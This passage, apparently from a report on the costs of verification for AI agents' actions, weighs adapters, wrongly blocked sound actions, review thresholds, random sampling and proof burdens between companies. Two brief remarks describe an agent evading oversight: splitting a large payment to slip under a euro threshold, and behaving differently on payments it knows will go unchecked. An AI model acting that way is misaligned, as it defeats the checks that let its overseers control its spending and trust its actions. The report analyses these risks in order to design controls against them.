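### An adapter for each runtime

Companies also need software that converts each runtime's records into a form others can use. Suppose eight runtimes have different formats:

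```
Translating between every pair:   8 × 7 / 2  =  28 translators
Translating to a shared format:                  8 adapters
```

Each translator here works in both directions. A ninth runtime would need eight more translators in the first arrangement but only one adapter in the second.

The count doesn't distinguish between kinds of adapter. Wang describes six ways to connect PCAA to a runtime, from code inside the runtime, which can stop an action, to an observer that receives a report afterwards. Wang gives no development times, but an observer is probably easier to build because it doesn't have to intervene. It also gives the company less control. Both kinds need updating when the runtime changes.

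### Good actions that a check stops

Requiring a justification can prevent useful work. By Feng and colleagues' figures, requiring answers to pass VeriCoT would have withheld correct answers to about two-thirds of all the tax-law questions.

VeryTrace's checker did much better on school mathematics, where it rejected 11.4% of sound solutions and accepted 9.7% of faulty ones. If it performed equally well on 200 payment traces, 190 of them sound, it would stop about 22 sound traces and 9 faulty ones, and let one faulty trace through. About 70% of the stopped payments would therefore have sound reasoning, and a reviewer who kept finding this might start approving stopped payments without looking.

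Systems also handle failed repairs differently. After the fifth failed round, VeryTrace's algorithm returns the model's last revision without checking it. That may be acceptable for answering a question, but a payment system would have to treat an unchecked revision as a refusal.

The Airlock refuses in such cases, so the company can miss a good purchase because a proof was slow. In the earlier example with a metered service, if the agent's prover needed three control steps, the request would expire even though the payment was safe. If the Airlock allowed more time, the agent would have to prove a harder statement, which in this example is false.

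Cautious accounting has a similar drawback. If the agent authorises up to 300 euros for the 250-euro invoice, the ledger reserves the full 300 and commitments reach 2,000 euros. The agent then cannot buy anything else until the system can safely release the difference, even if the bank charged no fee.

Writing reasons in a formal style can also change how well a model does the task. Hu and colleagues tested LogicTrack with seven models on eight benchmarks. It raised accuracy in 29 of the 56 combinations, lowered it in 18 and left it unchanged in nine. GPT-4o-mini improved from 54.3% to 79.9% on ProofWriter, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84.9% to 75.3% on QASC, a set of science questions. A company would have to measure the effect on its own tasks, because the average does not show losses as large as ten percentage points.

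### Choosing which actions to justify

Since most of these costs recur with each action, a company may want to justify only the actions where a mistake would be serious. Wang states the general aim as a constrained choice:

minimise the expected loss from missed cases, with expected review cost ≤ B

where B is the available budget for reviews. PCAA doesn't solve this problem mathematically, but its rules send only some actions to a person.

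For a single type of action, a simple comparison shows where to draw the line. A check is worth its cost if

p · d · L > k + s · D

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that the check catches the mistake, L the loss it prevents, k the computing cost, s the share of actions the check stops, and D the cost of reviewing a stopped action. Suppose 2% of payments are wrong and the check stops 90% of those and 10% of the rest, so that s is 0.116. If computing costs 10 cents and a review 1 euro, the check is worthwhile for possible losses above 12 euros. If a review takes half an hour of an accountant's time and costs 30 euros, the threshold rises to about 199 euros. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the reviewer always decides correctly, but they show that human time can matter far more than tokens.

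An action's possible loss can exceed its price. Sending an email is free, for example, but may make confidential data public. PCAA's details about an action's destination, content and reversibility would help in estimating the possible loss. A threshold in euros also needs to apply to running totals, because an agent could otherwise avoid it by splitting a large payment into small ones.

The runtime should choose which actions to check after the agent has requested them, because an agent that knew beforehand which payments would escape a check could behave differently on those. For low-stakes payments, the runtime could choose at random, although a small sample misses many errors. If ten of 200 payments are wrong and the company checks 20 at random, it has about one chance in three of finding none of the wrong ones.

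A checker can also select which steps to check within a trace. Zhong and colleagues suggest prioritizing steps that affect a constraint or the goal. For the invoice, this would mean checking the delivery and the total but not a remark about the supplier's friendly service.

### When the agents have different owners

Under Proof-Carrying Contracts, the travel agency's agent has to find the proofs, so the agency pays for the search and presumably includes it in its price. Gabbay's certificates divide the work the same way: the sender does the hard work of producing a proof, and the recipient can check it easily. This spares the recipient from analysing every request, but it also lets a recipient demand more proof than it needs at someone else's expense. Charging clients for each proof would give them a reason to request only those worth the price.

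The client also gives up time and money. Both parties must review the contract and verify the Airlock's software before they sign, and whoever hosts the Airlock may charge for it. The family's 300 euros stay locked up until the trip is arranged, for up to 30 days. At 5% annual interest, the full 30 days would cost about 1.23 euros, which is trivial for one trip but not for a company with thousands of such contracts.

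A company has less incentive to keep records that mainly benefit another company. The warehouse agent's owner pays to record the assumptions behind each delivery report, but the purchasing company gets most of the benefit. Unless their agreement specifies what the report must contain, the owner has little reason to provide more than Delivered(i).

Insurance or a deposit may be cheaper than a proof when money can make up for the loss. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a contract could compare payment instructions with the provider's statements and refund any discrepancy from reserved funds. But an automatic refund is another tool that moves money, so it needs the same analysis as the payment tool. Compensation also can't undo some harms, such as an agent sending a passport to a stranger.

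Fixed costs are hardest on small firms. Zhong and colleagues warn that the computing overhead of verification could concentrate its benefits among organisations with more resources. Ciliberto and colleagues hope that shared modules and templates will help smaller organisations, which could then hire agents they cannot inspect. Whether they can afford this will depend partly on what Airlock providers charge. A small supplier with a perfect delivery record could still lose a customer that demands proofs, unless the customer also provides the templates and the prover.
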